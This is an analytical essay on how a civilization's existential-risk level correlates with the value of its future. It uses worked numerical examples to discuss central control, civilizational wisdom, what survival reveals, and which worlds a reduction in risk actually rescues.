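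Nobody would know in advance whether a central government would turn out well. Suppose control reduces risk from 1% to 0.01%, and leads either to a decent order worth v per century, with probability 95%, or to a permanent tyranny, with probability 5%. Control is still worthwhile unless a century of tyranny is about 19 times as bad as an ordinary century is good. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions theories of value that give very strong priority to reducing suffering. On some of these theories, a century of tyranny would easily be that bad.

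This 5% differs from Caplan's. His estimate applies to the world as it is, and the chance of totalitarianism would presumably be higher if a world government already existed. But he includes regimes that last only a thousand years. Such a regime would be horrific for the people who lived under it, but even if each of its ten centuries were worth −v, a civilization that then recovered would lose only about 20v out of 9,999v. Nearly all the loss in this calculation comes from tyrannies that last far longer.

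The trade is much harder to justify if it stops growth. The earlier growth figures imply that a static civilization with a risk of 0.01% would have to keep 99% of its present value per century to match a civilization with linear growth and a risk of 1%. It would have to keep only 1% if the riskier civilization were also static.

Slowing growth loses far less value than stopping it. Suppose that each century is worth v more than the last in the riskier civilization, but only 0.01v more in the safer one. The riskier future is worth 9,900v and the safer one about a million v, because the safer civilization has much longer to grow. Central control therefore loses the most value if it prevents growth altogether. A government that relied on watching everyone might do this by forbidding distant settlements, because it couldn't watch them.

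### Safety without tyranny

But civilization may not need much central control. The Cato Institute argues that the world's problems don't require a world government. The essay *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that scholars who favour more global governance disagree about its form, and that some want a system much looser than a world state.

Many useful protections are local or technical. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own the machines. He also supports work on disease monitoring, air filters, and technology that makes secret weapons programmes easier to detect. More generally, people could try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. If cheap air filters could stop any airborne plague, nobody would need to monitor private homes in case someone was making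 one there.

Ćirković would go further and map the whole space of possible technologies, so that researchers could find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. He doesn't see this as a complete alternative to control. Somebody would still have to stop people from using the map to find weapons.

Decentralized defence works only if defence is practical. Bostrom warns that some weapons may be much easier to develop than any protection against them, and that destruction may keep its advantage even after people have invented everything possible. He suspects nuclear weapons may be like this. Central control is most useful in these cases, and even Ćirković accepts that a panopticon might be necessary if we are unlucky enough.

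The negative correlation between safety and value is weaker if destruction is easy in only some worlds. Suppose that three kinds of world are equally likely. In the first, defence is easy, and a free civilization has a risk of 0.01% per century, with each century worth v. In the other two, destruction is easy. The second accepts a harsh government, which lowers its risk to 0.01% per century but makes each century worth 0.1v. The third stays free, with a risk of 20% per century and each century worth v. The two safe worlds are worth 0.55v per century on average, compared with v in the dangerous one. If defence were not easy in any world, the average safe century would be worth only 0.1v.

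Central control could also make life better. Bostrom points out that a global authority could end wars, cut military spending, promote trade and solve environmental problems. It might also increase transfers to the poor. Effective policing could eliminate many crimes and make it easier to trust strangers. If these benefits outweighed the losses of freedom and diversity, worlds with central control would be both safer and better, and the correlation would be positive.

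Past totalitarian regimes are weak evidence about how cruel a stable world order would have to be. According to *The totalitarian threat*, only a small part of their brutality was needed to keep power. Most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A regime that wanted only to prevent catastrophes would not have that aim, but it would have the power to pursue it if its leaders changed their minds.

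### When a bad regime counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord calls a permanent tyranny an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" and, according to 80,000 Hours, counts it as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives. The blog post *Singleton* also treats a stable tyranny as an existential risk, though it argues that a single world government would help with most large risks. Classifying tyranny this way removes part of the negative correlation between safety and value by definition.

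Suppose civilization has a 20% chance of going extinct without central control, and a future worth 10 if it survives. Central control reduces the chance of extinction to 2%, but it also creates a 30% chance of a permanent dystopia worth nothing. In the remaining 68% of cases, civilization survives with a future worth 10.

| | Chance of survival | Average value of surviving futures | Expected value |
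|---|---|---|---|
| No central control | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Central control, if only extinction counts as a catastrophe | 98% | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Central control, if dystopia counts too | 68% | 10 | 6.8 |

If only extinction counts as existential catastrophe, central control makes civilization safer but makes surviving futures worse. If dystopia also counts, control makes civilization less safe and leaves surviving futures as good as before. The expected value of control is 6.8 under both definitions. Multiplying Surviving by Flourishing, as MacAskill and Trammell do, gives the right answer as long as both factors use the same definition.

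The definitions are easy to mix by accident because estimates of the two factors often come from different people. Someone who multiplied a 98% chance of avoiding extinction by the value of futures without dystopia would get 9.8 and wrongly prefer control. Counting dystopia as a catastrophe while also including it in the average value of surviving futures would count it twice and give 4.7.

Classifying dystopia as a catastrophe can also hide how bad it is, because MacAskill and Trammell's product gives every catastrophe a value of zero. If each dystopia in the example were worth −10, control would have an expected value of 3.8, but the product would still be 6.8.

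The milder losses from control make surviving futures worse whichever definition of existential catastrophe one uses. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The 5% loss under the strong world government clearly doesn't qualify, so a safe but slightly less free world would be a slightly worse surviving future.

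It is harder to say whether the arrival of a harsher regime is a catastrophe. A police state that keeps 1% of the value of each century but lasts a hundred times as long has the same expected value as the riskier civilization it replaced. Its arrival is therefore not a catastrophe in terms of expected value, but it loses 99% of the value of an equally long future at full value. Greaves discusses definitions based on expected value and on lost potential, and suggests that they agree when "potential" is understood in the best way. In this case, their agreement would depend on whether an equally safe and much freer future was ever realistically possible.

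People living under a new tyranny also could not be sure whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out that if an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, a takeover that seems permanent may turn out not to have been one, because the regime might eventually fall. Anyone estimating the future's value at the time would have to give some probability to that fall and include the value of whatever followed.

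## What survival reveals about a civilization

Central control makes a civilization safer by changing how its people live. A trait the civilization already has, such as how wisely it makes decisions, could also affect both its safety and its quality of life. Its survival would then be evidence about what it is like to live there. It might be unusually wise, or it might have collapsed before it could build anything dangerous enough to kill everyone.

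### Wisdom as a common cause

Sagan thought humanity is in danger because it has become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and Ord agrees. *High risk, low reward* explains that Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could grow up by acquiring civilizational virtues such as prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, fairness and unity. A group can have properties its members lack, so humanity as a whole might become more patient even if the average person didn't.

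Several of the virtues that help a civilization survive would also make life in it better. Countries that trust each other are less likely to fight a nuclear war, and they can also spend less on weapons. A government that prepares for pandemics will probably prepare for floods too. If possible futures differ mainly in how wise their civilizations are, safer futures will tend to be better.

But the virtues that prevent catastrophes aren't always the ones that make lives good. A prudent, patient and united empire could avoid every disaster for a million years and still keep slaves. The favourable argument therefore depends on prudence and compassion going together. They might, because people who care about others have more reason to prevent their deaths, and because a government that listens to its critics is more likely to hear about both injustices and dangers. These reasons make the link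 plausible, but they don't show that it always holds.

### How far virtue could reduce risk

Thorstad objects that Sagan and Ord say little about what wisdom is, why we should expect much more of it, or how it would end the time of perils. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad thinks this hope is reasonable, but doubts that such moderate and familiar trends could reduce risk by a large factor. He also notes that Bostrom attributes the hope to an optimist and doesn't claim that the rise would be enough even if it happened.

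Thorstad then looks at particular virtues. Unity would give decision-makers a reason to protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. Since many nations, he says, have at least 5% of the world's population, uniting them would multiply the number of people each decision-maker represents by at most twenty. The importance of reducing existential risk would therefore rise at most twentyfold. (In fact only India and China are that large. The factor would be nearer 25 for the United States, and 100 for a country with 1% of the world's people.)

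In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, if the incentive to reduce risk rose twentyfold, a planner who had already begun to give up consumption for safety would cut the hazard rate only about elevenfold. This assumes that the simulation's parameters are right and that the expected value of the future stays the same. An elevenfold cut would lower a risk of 20% per century to about 2%. Reaching 0.1% would require a 200-fold cut, and reaching 0.01% would require a 2,000-fold cut.

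The difference greatly affects the value of reducing risk today. In the earlier example with two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the post-peril risk is 0.1%, but only about 0.8v if it is 2%.

Unity could have a larger effect if growing wealth were also making the world safer, as it does in the simulation. But much of the effect would then come from wealth, and Thorstad also doubts that wealth makes the world safer.

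Governments find it hard to be patient because short election cycles push politicians towards quick results and people who haven't been born can't vote. Some have tried to correct for this with citizens' assemblies that represent future generations, or with commissioners whose job is to protect them. Thorstad accepts that such reforms have already led governments to pay more attention to the climate. But he doubts that they could persuade a largely impatient public to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

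He allows that some virtue, or several together, might still be enough. If unity, patience and prudence each cut risk tenfold, and their effects multiplied, risk would fall from 20% to 0.02%. But nobody has shown that any one of them would cut risk that much, and their effects would probably overlap. For example, unity and patience might both lead a government to close the most dangerous laboratories, but closing them reduces risk only once.

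These objections concern how far risk would fall, not whether wiser civilizations are safer and better. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the foolish one, risk is 20% per century and each century is worth one unit. In the wise one, risk is 10% and each century is worth two. Wisdom only halves the risk here, which is far too little to end the time of perils, but safety and value are still positively correlated. The future is worth 11 units on average, compared with 9.75 if safety and value were independent. If wisdom instead reduced risk to 0.01%, the future would be worth about 10,000 units, compared with 7,500 under independence. Thorstad's criticism therefore removes nearly all the value at stake, but it doesn't change the sign of the correlation.

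Thorstad also asks whether humanity will become much wiser, whereas the correlation only requires some possible civilizations to be wiser than others.

### When survival is improbable

In the last example, surviving one century raises the probability that the civilization is the wise one only from 50% to 53%. The more probable survival was beforehand, the less people can learn from it. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, learning that it survived can make any other fact at most 1.25 times as probable as before. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 100 times, so something true of one possible world in a hundred could be true of every world in which humanity survives.

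Someone who thinks that ordinary technological development will almost certainly kill everyone should expect any surviving civilization to have had an unusual history. Perhaps a small group used AI to seize power, and its regime lasted long enough to suppress later dangers. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres that AI developers needed, or civilization collapsed and people lost most of their knowledge. All of these could prevent extinction, and most would leave people poorer or less free. If this is how civilizations usually survive, the safety-value correlation is negative.

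The invented numbers below show how the mix of survivors depends on how likely an ordinary civilization is to survive. Wise civilizations and damaged ones (those that have collapsed, stagnated or fallen under a coup regime) each have an 80% chance of survival.

| Kind of civilization | Share of possible worlds | Value if it survives | Share of survivors if 90% of ordinary civilizations survive | Share of survivors if 1% of ordinary civilizations survive |
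|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually wise | 5% | 10 | 4.5% | 45% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 91% | 10% |
| Damaged | 5% | 1 | 4.5% | 45% |

The average survivor is worth 5.0 when ordinary civilizations usually survive and 5.4 when they hardly ever do. The two figures are close only because wise and damaged civilizations happen to be equally common. If damaged ones are three times as common as wise ones, with the same total, the average is 4.8 in the optimistic case and 3.4 in the pessimistic one. With the proportions reversed, it is 5.2 and 7.5. An optimist can nearly ignore the question of which unusual civilizations are more common. For a pessimist it settles whether survival is good news about the quality of the future, and there is very little evidence to go on. (Even then, the average survivor may differ from the worlds that a particular intervention rescues.)

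Survivors also vary more when ordinary civilizations rarely survive. In the table, the standard deviation of their value is about three times as large in the pessimistic case. A map can illustrate this. Each point is a possible world, and the most probable worlds lie near the centre. Flags are scattered across the map at random, green for survival and red for extinction, and each world shares the fate of the nearest flag. If green flags surround the centre, most survivors are close together and much alike, but if red flags do, the survivors are in separate green regions that may be far apart.

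Improbable survival makes for varied survivors only if there are several quite different ways to survive. If only a collapse could save humanity, for example, every survivor would be a collapsed civilization, and survivors would vary less than possible worlds do in general.

When humanity could survive for very different reasons, it is hard to find an action that would improve all the surviving futures. Suppose AI developers would build something fatal if governments were only as sensible as most people expect. Humanity might survive because governments were more sensible and responded to early warnings, or because they were less sensible and started a nuclear war over something trivial, which stopped AI development. Giving governments more power over the developers could make the future better in the first case and worse in the second. A great upheaval could also undo earlier reforms, for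 example if a coup replaced a carefully improved constitution.

### How survival could change moral beliefs

Survival can also be evidence about morality, if a moral question and the level of danger depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose someone isn't sure whether human minds are special in some deep way. If they are, machines probably can't match them, and animals probably matter less than people. Otherwise, human-level AI is probably possible, and animals probably have as much moral weight as people. Suppose also that human-level AI would be very dangerous.

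To put numbers on this, let the probability that humans are special be 30%. If they are, there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is possible and a 10% chance that animals have equal moral weight. If they aren't, the chances are 90% and 80%. Humanity has a 90% chance of survival if human-level AI is impossible, and a 10% chance if it is possible. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities:

| Are humans special? | Is human-level AI possible? | Possibilities | Survivors |
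|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 270 | 243 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 3 |
| No | No | 70 | 63 |
| No | Yes | 630 | 63 |

Before any news of survival, animals have equal weight in a tenth of the 300 possibilities where humans are special and in four-fifths of the other 700, for a total of 590 out of 1,000, or 59%. Civilization survives in 372 of the possibilities, and humans are special in 246 of those. Animals have equal weight in a tenth of those 246 and in four-fifths of the remaining 126, or about 125 out of 372 (34%). Learning that civilization survived therefore lowers the credence that animals matter as much as people from 59% to 34%, without any new information about animals.

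The update is so large because human-level AI makes survival so much less likely. If humanity had an 80% instead of a 10% chance of surviving it, the credence would fall only from 59% to 58%. It wouldn't fall at all if survival were equally unlikely with and without human-level AI.

Such an update could greatly change the estimated value of a surviving future. Suppose that survivors farm animals on an enormous scale, so that their future is worth 10 if animals matter less than people and −5 if they matter equally. Someone who used the original 59% would value a surviving future at about 1.2. Someone who used the 34% would value it at about 4.9. (Both figures assume that it makes sense to compare value across rival moral views, which many philosophers doubt.)

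Which way survival should shift our views depends on what human minds have that machines might lack. If machines can't match human minds because all living brains have something that computers lack, then animals have it too. Survival would then be evidence for a view on which animals matter more.

### Survival by luck

Improbable survival doesn't always reveal much about a civilization. Suppose that humanity's fate depends on a single attempt to train a powerful AI system. Training starts from random numbers, and 1% of the possible starting numbers lead to a harmless system, while the rest lead to one that kills everyone. The few civilizations that survived would do so by luck and would be no wiser, richer or freer than those that perished, so the chance of survival would have no correlation with value.

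A pessimist who expects most survivors to be ordinary civilizations saved by luck of this kind has to be confident that wisdom, collapse and coups would hardly ever save anyone. If the 1% of ordinary civilizations that survive in the earlier table do so by luck, they make up just a tenth of the survivors. They would be a majority only if wise and damaged survivors together were less than 0.9% of all possible worlds, rather than the 8% in the table.

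If an existing trait explains survival instead, the survivors may have good futures that were never in doubt. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of flourishing. That 10% could mean that the outcome is open and depends on what people do. It could also mean that the person is about 90% sure humanity is effectively doomed and otherwise thinks flourishing is almost guaranteed, in which case nobody could do much to change the outcome. An action that multiplies the odds of flourishing by 1.1 raises a 10% chance by about 0.9 percentage points, but a 1% or 99% chance by only about 0.1. On Forethought's numbers, efforts to promote flourishing look about half as promising after allowing for uncertainty about how likely it is by default.

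## Which worlds a reduction in risk rescues

Reducing risk makes no difference to a civilization that would have survived anyway, so the benefit comes from the worlds it rescues, which may be quite unlike the typical surviving world. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) argued that even if the future is good on average, the future of a world that someone narrowly saved may not be.

### Asteroids and wars

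Nobody knows how peaceful people can become. Violence might keep declining until there are no wars, or people might never get below, say, one world war per century. Asteroids strike peaceful and violent civilizations equally often, so someone who deflects one saves a world with an average level of violence. War is much more likely to destroy a violent civilization, so someone who prevents a war that would have destroyed civilization has probably saved a violent one, with more wars and cruelty ahead of it, even if nobody ever finds out that the war would have happened. Preventing a war only has an effect in worlds where it would otherwise have happened, so its value depends on what those worlds are like.

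In Trammell's extreme case, the future is very good if people are peaceful and very bad if they are violent. A final war would then mostly prevent the bad future, like a fuse "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn". Someone who believed this could want to deflect asteroids and still oppose groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tries to prevent nuclear war. If the violent future is also good, but less good than the peaceful one, preventing war is still worthwhile, but less so than preventing an equally likely asteroid strike.

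A commenter on *Which World Gets Saved* recalled a similar idea from the researcher Seth Baum. If people recover quickly from a collapse, it may be better for a violent civilization to destroy itself before it can build anything that would end the species.

Another reader objected that much of the risk comes from accidents, which don't show that people are violent. Trammell accepted that preventing nuclear war might therefore not be very different from deflecting asteroids. But accidents threaten some civilizations more than others. A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if countries keep missiles ready to fire at each other, which is more likely if they distrust each other. Preventing accidents probably still rescues worse worlds than deflecting asteroids does, though the difference is smaller than for preventing deliberate wars.

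### Well-run and badly-run worlds

MacAskill and Trammell put numbers on this idea in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) on the basic case for better futures. They suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, which means that its future, if it survives, is worth 19% as much as the best feasible one. A badly-run world has a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. Out of 1,000 equally likely possible worlds:

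| | Well run | Badly run | Average Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible worlds | 500 | 500 | 10% |
| Worlds that survive | 490 | 310 | 12% |
| Worlds that perish | 10 | 190 | 1.9% |

If an effort to reduce risk is equally likely to save any of the 200 worlds that would perish, a rescued world has a 95% chance of being badly run. The expected Flourishing of a rescued world is 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% one would expect without considering which worlds need rescuing.

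Assuming independence here understates the value of the whole future and overstates the value of removing all risk. It gives 80% × 10%, or 0.080, for the whole future, when the correct figure is 0.096. It gives 20% × 10%, or 0.020, for removing all risk, when the correct figure is 0.0038. Both errors are equal in size to the covariance between survival and value, which is 0.0162. If no world perished, the future would be worth 0.10 on average. A positive correlation between safety and value means that more of this value is already in worlds that survive, so removing the risk adds less.

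Using the correct Flourishing for survivors, 12%, makes the second mistake slightly worse. Multiplying it by the 20% risk gives a gain of 0.024 from removing all risk, more than six times the true gain. The error comes from treating Flourishing as fixed while Surviving rises. Removing all risk would add 200 mostly badly run worlds to the 800 survivors, so Surviving would rise from 80% to 100% but Flourishing would fall from 12% to 10%.

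These results depend on large differences between the two kinds of world. In the example, badly-run worlds are 19 times as dangerous as well-run ones, and their futures are worth a nineteenth as much. If the risks were 10% and 30% instead, the average risk would still be 20%, but a rescued world would have an expected Flourishing of 5.5%. With risks of 15% and 25%, its expected Flourishing would be nearly 8%. Nobody has measured how much more dangerous badly-run civilizations are, so the example shows how the effect works but not how large it is.

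A small change to the example turns the risk into Trammell's fuse. If a badly-run future were worth slightly less than −1%, rescued worlds would be bad on average, even though the average value of all possible worlds would still be about 9%. A footnote in the *Supplement* says this is plausible on some moral views, because worlds with high existential risk may also be the ones where people carry out terrible threats or cause astronomical suffering.

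Even when every future is good, a rescue could do harm if something better would have followed the catastrophe. Forethought thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. Suppose the chance of this is 50%, and the new civilization would be equally likely to be run well or badly, with the same risks as before. Its future would be worth 9.6% on average, so a 50% chance of it is worth 4.8%, more than twice the value of a rescued human world. This comparison leaves out the deaths in the catastrophe. It also assumes that the new species would be no more likely than humanity to run its world badly, which is a guess.

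### How a reduction in risk is spread across worlds

The 1.9% figure is based on the assumption that an effort prevents the same fraction of catastrophes in well-run and badly run worlds. Badly run worlds have 19 times as many catastrophes, so the effort rescues 19 badly run worlds for every well-run one. An effort that lowered risk by the same number of percentage points in every world would rescue equal numbers of well-run and badly run worlds.

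In each row of this table, the average risk falls by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%.

| Effect on risk | Risk in well-run worlds falls from 2% to | Risk in badly-run worlds falls from 38% to | Average Flourishing of rescued worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction everywhere | 1.9% | 36.1% | 1.9% |
| Same number of points everywhere | 1% | 37% | 10% |
| Well-run worlds only | 0% | 38% | 19% |
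| Badly-run worlds only | 2% | 36% | 1% |

The value of the same average reduction in risk can thus vary by a factor of up to 19, depending on which worlds it happens in. Well-run worlds may have few easy ways left to become safer, while badly-run worlds may have many that they fail to use. Efforts also differ in where they work. A treaty works best among governments that keep their promises, while a charity's stockpile of protective masks could save people under almost any government. But for the rescued worlds to be average, an effort would have to remove 19 times as large a share of the risk in well-run worlds as in badly-run ones.

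Asteroid deflection comes closer to an equal cut in percentage points, because asteroids are equally dangerous to every civilization. Suppose an asteroid would arrive before any of the other dangers. The worlds saved from it are average at first, but they still have to survive the other dangers, which 98% of the well-run worlds do, compared with 62% of the badly-run ones. The worlds that last are therefore the same mix as the survivors in the first table, with an average Flourishing of 12%.

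Some longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priority is to make the far future long and good, assume that every reduction in extinction risk follows this pattern. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, builds the assumption into a model so that he can examine the longtermist argument. The model has four possible futures:

- a long happy one, worth 10^19 years of excellent life
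- a long miserable one, exactly as bad as the happy one is good
- a mediocre one, worth far less than the happy one
- early extinction.

In Pettigrew's example, the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, and a charity lowers the chance of early extinction by one in 100,000. (Pettigrew writes one in 10,000, but his formulas use the smaller number.) The other futures gain this probability in proportion to how likely they already are, so the happy future gains 100 times as much as the miserable one. On these assumptions, the charity adds about a billion years of excellent life in expectation.

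If rescued worlds are worse than ordinary survivors, the miserable future should get a larger share than it has now. In Forethought's example, the odds of being well run are 30 times lower for a rescued world than for a survivor. The same drop would reduce Pettigrew's odds of happiness over misery from 100:1 to about 3:1. If rescued worlds were still as likely to have one of the two long futures, the charity would do about 45% less good. It would do harm only if the odds fell more than a hundredfold.

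Pettigrew's main argument doesn't depend on this change. He thinks people may, and perhaps should, give extra weight to the worst outcomes in moral choices. Even a moderately risk-averse person should then prefer to hasten extinction, because preventing it slightly raises the chance of the miserable future. He also considers a charity that makes happy futures more likely relative to miserable ones. This can reverse the conclusion for a moderately risk-averse person, but not for a much more risk-averse one. If rescued worlds are unusually likely to be miserable, preventing extinction looks even worse to a risk-averse person.

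### Whether a rescued world stays dangerous

MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in the *Supplement* that rescued worlds are probably less likely than others to survive later centuries. Most preventable catastrophes happen where risk is high, so a world that has just escaped one will probably face more danger than average.

Suppose that each world in the example faces its present risk again in each of the next two centuries, then becomes safe. If every world survived this century, the average future would be worth 9.3%. The average rescued future is worth 1.3%, so the gap is sevenfold instead of fivefold. Further dangerous centuries would widen the gap, but never beyond tenfold, because one in 20 rescued worlds is well run, compared with one in two of all possible worlds.

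The effect can be larger when worlds differ mainly in how long they last. In the earlier example of two equally likely worlds, with permanent risks of 1% and 0.01% per century, an average world can expect 5,049 more centuries. But if an effort prevents the same fraction of catastrophes in both worlds, 99% of its rescues are in the riskier one, so a rescued world can expect only 197. (Averaging the two rates, which gave the wrong length for the future as a whole, gives the right length for a rescued world.)

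This difference would disappear if a world's present risk had nothing to do with its later risk. A civilization rescued from destroying itself with a technology that nobody will ever need again might be perfectly safe afterward, but one full of people who want to kill everyone would still be in danger. A reader of *Which World Gets Saved* gives the example of an effort against bioterrorism. If the effort prevents extinction, there must be people willing and able to kill everyone, and they may try another technology next. People working on this danger might therefore do better to seek general protections against such attackers than to guard against one biological technique.

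Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, takes a more extreme view of what happens after a rescue. Reducing extinction risk makes futures with almost no value less likely, but it need not make astronomically valuable ones much more likely. Grilo expects most of the probability to go to futures only slightly better than extinction, such as ones where humanity avoids one disaster but dies out in another soon afterwards.

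Suppose an effort lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point. If all of that probability goes to futures worth 10 units, the expected gain is 0.1 units. If a millionth of it goes to a future worth 10^40 units, the expected gain is 10^32 units. So the gain is small only if the share that goes to such valuable futures is astronomically small.

If risk stayed at 20% per century forever, a rescued world would have about one chance in 10^97 of lasting 1,000 centuries. But the chance is that small only if we are nearly certain that risk will never fall. In the example with 1% and 0.01% risks, only one rescued world in a hundred has the lower risk, but those worlds account for half of the expected 197 centuries.

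Futures with similar values can also have different causes. Someone who steps out of the path of a bus at 22 usually lives for decades, even though dying a minute later would be closer in value to dying under the bus. The future after a rescue depends on the dangers that remain, and there is no general reason to expect them to kill everyone soon. Grilo's argument is a good reason not to assume that every rescue leads to a vast future, but it doesn't show that almost none do.

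### Whether bad worlds stay bad

Rescued worlds can also become better. A reader of *Which World Gets Saved* objected that the argument about war assumes a fixed human nature. Culture and circumstances strongly influence behavior, and over centuries people might learn to reduce violence much further or even change their own biology. A war that nearly happened this century would then be weak evidence about life in a thousand years.

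Trammell agreed that this weakens the example of nuclear war, but replied that the general argument doesn't depend on psychology, since a near-catastrophe might also reveal something about technology. The reader answered that the laws of physics may limit what people can build, but whether they use it well is up to them, and they can change.

If badly run worlds in Forethought's example had even a 10% chance of becoming well run after this century, the average rescued future would be worth about a third of the overall average, instead of a fifth. With a 50% chance, it would be worth 72% of that average. Lock-in would prevent such improvement, so the prospects of a rescued world depend partly on whether its worst features become permanent before people can correct them.

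Another reader doubted that we need to think much about which world we are saving. On this view, the value of the long-run future depends mainly on broad facts that are the same in every world:

- People usually seek what makes them happy.
- Pleasure is probably no harder to create than pain.
- Societies will probably have more recreation and rewards than punishment.

Trammell replied that a careful analysis might well support this view, but that people should do the analysis before relying on the result.

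If such facts account for most of the value, rescued worlds will be nearly as good as others. Suppose these facts add 50 percentage points to the Flourishing of every world in Forethought's example. Well-run futures are then worth 69% and badly run ones 51%. A rescued future is worth 51.9% on average, about an eighth less than the overall average of 60%. This is a strong reply to the claim that rescues might do harm. But it requires futures to have similar values, which doesn't follow from their probably being good, since a future worth 1% and one worth 19% are both good.

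Some broad facts are also unknown, and one that affects both risk and value can make rescued worlds better than average. The potential of AI algorithms, in Forethought's earlier example, is a fact of this kind. Suppose that high and low potential are equally likely, with takeover risks of 30% and 10% and surviving futures worth 15% and 5%. Someone who prevents the same fraction of takeovers in both cases has a 75% chance of saving the world with high potential. The average rescued future is worth 12.5%, compared with 10% overall. (This calculation measures both worlds against the same best feasible future. Comparing each with its own best future could hide the benefit of better algorithms.)

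Forethought still favours the argument about badly-run worlds because the effects of better algorithms are so uncertain, though it admits this is debatable. But the same uncertainty applies to bad government. A better reason to favour the argument is that incompetence could make almost any danger worse, from pandemics to nuclear war, while the potential of algorithms matters mainly for AI. For AI takeover, however, it isn't clear whether rescued worlds would be better or worse than average.

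### Efforts that also improve the future

Lukas Gloor, in a 2022 comment on Trammell's post, wondered whether it is fishy to imagine only the worlds in which one's contribution makes the difference between survival and extinction. If an effort changes only the chance of survival, considering only those worlds is a correct way to calculate its value, because it has no effect in all other worlds. But most efforts have other effects, including in worlds that would have survived anyway.

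Such side effects can easily outweigh the rescues. In the earlier table, cutting every world's risk by the same proportion, enough to lower the average by one point, is worth 0.00019. The whole future is worth 0.096, so an effort that also made every surviving future 0.2% better would double its benefit, and one that made them 0.2% worse would cancel it.

Reducing extinction risk may also improve the futures in which humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that most disasters that could cause extinction are much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors. Society might then collapse and recover with worse values, or race to develop dangerous technology in a world of scarcity and war. Efforts to prevent extinction often prevent these lesser disasters too, which they roughly estimate increases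 the long-term benefit by about half. They make an exception for misaligned AI, which they think is more likely to cause complete extinction than a disaster from which people recover.

Forethought gives similar reasons for preventing disasters that fall short of extinction. Such disasters could destroy existing democracies, which might never return, because today's level of democracy seems to owe a lot to luck. The culture that followed would probably be less trusting, less cooperative, and less open to new moral ideas.

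This side benefit also depends on which worlds get saved, because badly-run worlds presumably have more of the lesser disasters too, and preventing a collapse is worth less in a world that was heading for a poor future anyway. If the lesser disasters are concentrated in badly-run worlds to the same degree as extinction, the side benefit could also shrink about fivefold, and would still add only 50% to the value of the rescues.

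Cooperation is more promising because it can change how the world is run. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that efforts to reduce extinction risk often promote coordination, peace and stability, for example through agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Disease monitoring can also make countries feel less threatened by biological attack. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect targeted projects to have smaller and less certain effects of this kind than broad attempts to promote peace. So the side benefit may be weakest for projects that people choose because they prevent extinction most directly.

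A broad effort can also rescue better worlds. Trammell discusses attempts to make people care about more kinds of beings, such as animals. If these attempts succeed, they may reduce war and therefore existential risk. But they reduce risk only in worlds where people become more compassionate, so the worlds they rescue are disproportionately good.

If a reform turned a badly-run world in Forethought's example into a well-run one, the world's risk would fall from 38% to 2%, and every world the reform rescued would have a Flourishing of 19%. Suppose a technical project were instead certain to remove all the risk from a badly-run world but left it badly run. The reform would have a higher expected value than this project if its chance of success were above about 2%. Even that chance would be hard to achieve, since nobody knows how to reform a whole civilization.

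### Whether one's own choice is evidence

Trammell also asks whether people who choose to reduce risk should treat their own choice as evidence about the future. Their effort may be a sign that many others care about the future too. One of Trammell's readers suggested that our efforts to limit the harm that malicious people do are evidence that others will limit it later.

The answer depends on one's theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it brings about. Evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good the world would probably be, given that one had chosen it. The two can disagree if an action does slight harm but is evidence of a good future.

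Suppose badly-run futures are worth −2%, while everything else in Forethought's example stays the same. Rescued worlds are then slightly bad on average, so an equal proportional cut that lowers average risk by one point loses about 0.0001 in expected value. Now suppose choosing to make this cut would raise one's credence that the world is well run from 50% to 51%. This change raises the expected value of the future by 0.002, about 20 times the loss. The cut is therefore worth making under evidential decision theory, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice doesn't cause the world to be better run.

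The earlier calculations hold under both theories. In Forethought's example, most rescued worlds are badly run because most catastrophes would happen in badly run worlds, and even someone who cares only about an action's consequences has to take that into account. The theories differ only in how they treat the extra evidence from the choice itself, and Trammell declined to take a side. That evidence may often be weak. Someone who already knows how much they, and people like them, care about the future learns little more by acting on that concern, and in that case both theories lead to the same choice.

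## How far the correlation moves estimates and priorities

Worlds rescued by reducing existential risk may be better or worse than average, but published estimates of the value of reducing that risk mostly leave this out. To include it, a model would have to assign a probability to each combination of a future's risk level and value, which none of the three models in this section does.

### How three models pair risk with value

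Sittler's formula can allow for a link between survival and quality, much as Flourishing can, because its averages for population and quality of life at each date include only futures that survive to that date. But he drops this link when he calculates the value of reducing risk. He raises the chance of survival and leaves the later population unchanged, so he treats worlds saved by the reduction the same as worlds that would have survived anyway. He notes that a computer simulation could avoid his independence assumptions, but he doesn't build one.

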